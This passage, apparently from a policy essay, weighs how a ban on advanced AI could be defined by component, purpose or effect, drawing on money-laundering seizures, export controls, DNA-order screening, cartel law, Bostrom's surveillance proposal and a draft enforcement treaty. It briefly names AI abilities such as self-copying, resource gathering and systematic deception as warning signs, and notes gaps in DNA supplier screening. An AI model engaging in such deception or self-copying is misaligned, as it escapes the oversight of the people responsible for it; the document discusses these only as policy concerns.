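As Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* reports, Congress narrowed the law in 2019. The IRS can now seize money for being split into smaller transactions only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. Anyone writing a ban on splitting AI research should probably start with a similar limit.

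The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes much of the reporting system behind the offence, counts more than 28.7 million reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 78,000 a day. According to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024), law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports in the decade to 2023. The IRS replies to such criticism that in almost 89 per cent of its criminal investigations in 2025, banks or other businesses had filed a report about the main suspect. But a suspect who handles a lot of cash will have reports on file whether or not they help. A better measure of what the system adds is that 11.7 per cent of the investigations began with a report.

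### Exporters, DNA suppliers and cartels

Export controls start with lists of sensitive goods, but weapons programmes also need ordinary pumps, valves and metal tubes. The United States therefore added catch-all controls in the early 1990s. An exporter needs a licence for any item, listed or not, if they know it will help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, and investigators can infer knowledge from warning signs the exporter ignored, such as a bakery ordering advanced industrial equipment. The government must prove intent to impose criminal penalties, but not civil fines.

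These controls depend heavily on what each supplier can find out. In 2003, American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying thousands of parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The company said it hadn't known what they were for, and the Malaysian police accepted this. Malaysia had no catch-all law at the time and passed one in 2010. But even a good law can't make a supplier liable for a plan that nobody in the company could have guessed, and the institute's departments would often be unable to guess the plan behind their work.

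Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Each company can check its own orders, but a customer may split an order among several suppliers, which don't normally see one another's records. Splitting an order is not itself an offence in most countries, although national laws against biological weapons punish anyone who makes or keeps a dangerous agent without a peaceful purpose. Since 2024, American policy has relied mainly on telling federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The White House ordered a revision of that policy in 2025.

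Screening has a patchy record. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, in a test the FBI approved, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Critics objected that the orders came from a genuine biosafety organisation, which suppliers may lawfully serve. Governments could require suppliers to check customers' identities and share records through a central service. That service would hold the research plans of nearly every biotechnology company, which is a serious drawback even if it keeps them secret.

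Competition law has the longest history of dealing with harmful combinations of innocent acts. In 1905 American meatpackers argued that each of their acts was lawful on its own. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the plan may make the parts unlawful". Liability requires an agreement, but nobody needs to have signed one. In 1934 a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices, and each copy named all eight. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court held in 1939 that this was enough to infer a conspiracy, because each distributor knew the plan needed the others.

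Matching a rival's price without an agreement is legal. The law can therefore cover landlords who knowingly share private data through RealPage, but probably not programs that learn by themselves to keep prices high.

Even deliberate cartels often survive for years. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that a price-fixing cartel in America had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of being caught in a given year. At 15 per cent, a cartel has a 44 per cent chance of going uncaught for five years. The authorities have since offered immunity to the first member to confess, which has exposed many more cartels. A government enforcing a ban on AI could make the same offer at little expense, but it would work only if some members of the collective understood the plan.

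### Should a ban name the outcome it fears?

All these rules apply only if somebody has a purpose, or at least ignores one, but a ban on AI is also meant to prevent harm that nobody intends. Some campaigners therefore define the banned technology by its outcome, as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post by a corporate lawyer on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rule defined by extinction can't take effect until extinction has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.

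The lawyer also expects trouble if politicians limit an easily measured proxy, such as the computation used in training. Companies would stay under the limit while building nearly the same thing, much as multinationals legally avoid tax. The lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with perhaps 80 per cent of what tax law is meant to prevent, and proposes instead banning specific abilities that come before a catastrophe, such as self-copying, gathering resources or systematic deception, and punishing developers whether or not they meant any harm.

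The post's model is nuclear arms control, which has thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg for 300 km. These numbers support the argument less well than they seem to. Inspectors use the first two to plan their work, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the threshold. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement among exporters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon, and members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Nuclear law therefore works more like the chemical treaty, combining a broad prohibition with measurable quantities that help inspectors.

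One reader replied that most proposals already limit computation or chips, and the lawyer conceded that the outcome definition is more common in campaigning than in drafts. Others discussed the American ban on assault weapons, which named particular models and features and so gave courts something definite to apply. But a precise definition can still cover the wrong things. A critic in the thread said that many of the features were cosmetic and that the ban left more powerful hunting rifles on sale.

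A reader in Tokyo defended vague rules by pointing to Japan's tax authority, which he said punishes companies that obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. He said the authority also publishes guidance, but isn't bound by it if someone exploits a loophole in bad faith. The lawyer worried that such decisions would be subjective and that companies would move dangerous work abroad. Another reader wanted to start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as scientists learned more. This is sensible when the rule covers a few AI companies, but it would be far more burdensome if the rule also covered everyone who works in a group.

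The proposed list of early warning abilities is even less useful when the target is a collective. A program that can copy itself or gather resources is unusual and alarming. But a fast-food chain copies itself whenever it opens a branch, every company gathers resources, and any group of people can lie, so the list can't separate a dangerous institute from an ordinary business.

### Four organisations under three rules

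Suppose the component rule limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The purpose rule forbids people from combining tools and staff to build a weapon of mass destruction, overthrow a government or develop banned AI. The effect rule forbids any group from gaining the ability to do those things or to cause a disaster on the same scale.

| Organisation | Rule by component | Rule by purpose | Rule by effect |
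|---|---|---|---|
| Institute making an enzyme | Left alone, unless one tool is too large | Left alone, but inspectors may ask it to explain its work | Wrongly caught, because it could also design a toxin |
| Institute secretly designing a pathogen | Escapes | Caught if someone finds evidence of the aim | Caught if someone detects the ability |
| University | Wrongly caught if its biologists train a very large protein model | Left alone, apart from checks on a few laboratories | Wrongly caught in several departments |
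| Stock exchange | Left alone | Escapes even if its traders cause a disaster, because nobody intends it | Caught if its rules could produce such a disaster |
| Pharmaceutical firm | Wrongly caught if its drug model passes the limit | Left alone, with more record-keeping | Wrongly caught, because the skills that make a vaccine can also make a weapon |

The purpose rule comes out best in the table only on the assumption that investigators can identify a purpose correctly. Suppose 100,000 laboratories and companies have the relevant skills and ten of them are plotting. A screening system flags nine of the ten, along with one in every hundred honest organisations. That is about 1,000 honest organisations, so fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged are guilty. This is much worse than the 9 per cent of cases in which TIGTA linked the seized money to crime. Screening can still help investigators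 decide where to make polite enquiries, but closing laboratories because they were flagged would be disastrous.

A stock market crash that nobody wanted calls for different trading rules rather than better detective work. Exchanges change their rules in this way when they introduce automatic pauses, and a securities regulator can do the same without deciding whether a market is an artificial intelligence.

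### What an effect rule would have to watch

Scientists can acquire a dangerous ability by accident. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had instead produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. If something similar happened with a human virus, the researchers would have broken an effect rule before they knew they had anything to report.

Read literally, the rule would also cover governments with nuclear weapons, the armies that could overthrow those governments, and many public health laboratories. Lawmakers could exempt medicine, defence and peaceful research, but they would then have to ask what each group intended, which would make the rule depend on purpose instead of effect.

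Enforcing the literal version of the ban would mean monitoring what people know how to do. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. If one inspector could follow the work of 50 researchers, this would take about 178,000 inspectors, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a total staff of about 500.

Bostrom considers a still larger system in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can make a nuclear explosion by baking sand in a microwave oven. In another, many people each gain a little from an activity whose combined effect is ruinous. This second example matches the collective that causes a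 disaster nobody chose.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued progress will eventually produce technology that makes devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global government are weak and people have a wide range of motives. He counts the death of 15 per cent of the world's population as devastation. If a few people anywhere could cause it, police would have to stop them beforehand. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings, and officials would check anything it flagged as suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this system now and acknowledges that it could support a tyranny, but he thinks the ability to introduce it quickly might one day save civilisation.

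Hanson objected that Bostrom looked much harder at the dangers of too little government than at those of too much. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had argued in 2008 that a world government would make totalitarianism more durable, since it would have no foreign rivals and its citizens could not compare their lives with anyone else's. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world state would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That number is a guess, like most probabilities in this debate, but anyone who accepts tags as insurance against a black ball also has to consider the danger that the tags themselves pose.

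Bostrom's case for constant surveillance is also strongest for very small groups. A project that needs 5,000 people gives the authorities many chances to notice it before it succeeds, even if nobody has to wear a camera.

### The case for leaving collectives out

The simplest policy is a ban that covers AI but not groups of people. Murder, treason and biological weapons would remain illegal, so the institute still couldn't lawfully build a plague. The exemption would only spare organisations from having to prove to an AI regulator that they were harmless.

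Large groups usually work slowly enough for governments to respond. They rent buildings, buy materials, and hire and dismiss people, all of which leaves evidence. Their opponents are also large groups, and a government usually has more people and better information than the organisation it is trying to stop.

The fourth safeguard is that the people needed to carry out a plot may refuse, even at the last moment. In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, prime minister, defence minister and head of the KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded nearly everything they needed, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed after three days.

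This case for an exemption is convincing as long as people do most of the work. Narrow tools weaken the safeguards unevenly. They weaken refusal most, because they replace soldiers and laboratory workers who might have refused to take part. Projects also become less visible as they need fewer staff and smaller buildings, though their materials may still reveal them. Automating each step removes some of the delay, but a project can stay slow for years until somebody automates the last difficult part.

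Opposition from others with the same tools should last longer. If the institute can buy a tool, so can the police, and if a tool finds weaknesses in software, defenders can repair them. Biology is a worrying exception, because an attacker may need only one working pathogen while defenders have to protect everybody. *Gradual Disempowerment* also gives a reason not to rely too much on governments for this opposition, since they too could come to need fewer people.

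Lawmakers could let an organisation keep the exemption only while its staff really influence what it produces, rather than approving it nominally. Regulators could check this with the planted-error test, and would need to test only groups that combine powerful tools with work on a short list of dangers, such as pathogens. That would be far cheaper than enforcing an effect rule. It would still miss a group whose staff think carefully and willingly build a weapon, so the criminal law would have to cover that case.

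### The people who enforce the ban

Any agency that enforces the ban will also be a collective with tools. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council that begins with the United States and China would run a system of inspectors, intelligence agencies and monitored chips. If a country seemed to be building ASI, members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. To keep governments from abusing this system, Scher and colleagues suggest multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency.

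The enforcer would be the first to break a literal effect rule, since it is meant to be able to overpower any project in the world. It would also lack the main safeguard on other collectives, because no outside organisation could oppose it as an equal. The best protection is probably that its two leading members distrust each other and would each monitor the other independently. That protection would fail if they privately agreed to build ASI together.

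The tax seizures show how enforcement can go wrong without anyone conspiring to abuse it. Agencies that helped with an investigation could ask for up to 80 per cent of the money. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in splitting cases that TIGTA examined, $25.3 million went to other agencies. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement, and only one of the 252 owners whose money was legal took a case far enough for a judge to decide it. The auditors concluded that a programme meant to disrupt criminal enterprises had mostly pursued people with lawful incomes. They also complained that officials had at first improperly withheld or blacked out much of the information they had requested.

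The press, campaigners and congressional hearings helped correct this. In October 2014 the tax authority announced that it would stop most such seizures, and the number of investigations with civil seizures for splitting fell from 171 that year to 22 the next. An agency that keeps its methods secret for fear of helping someone build ASI would be harder to correct, because journalists and auditors would see less of its work.

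Mistakes become harder to undo over time. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash in 1972. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 per cent every year since 2014. Members of Congress were still asking for a higher threshold in July 2026 (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

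Inflation makes a fixed cash limit cover more and more harmless transactions, whereas a fixed limit on training computation becomes too lenient as training methods improve. An enforcer that updates neither its thresholds nor its definitions for 30 years could end up harassing universities over old software while a small group builds something dangerous below the limit.

Scher and colleagues expect the halt may last for decades. They would consider lifting it after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed on the methods, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Somebody will have to decide when these conditions are met, and many of the people who know enough to judge will work for the enforcer, whose budget depends on the danger continuing. Governments could write an expiry date into the treaty to force a review before renewal, but then anyone who wants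 to build ASI would know how long they have to wait.
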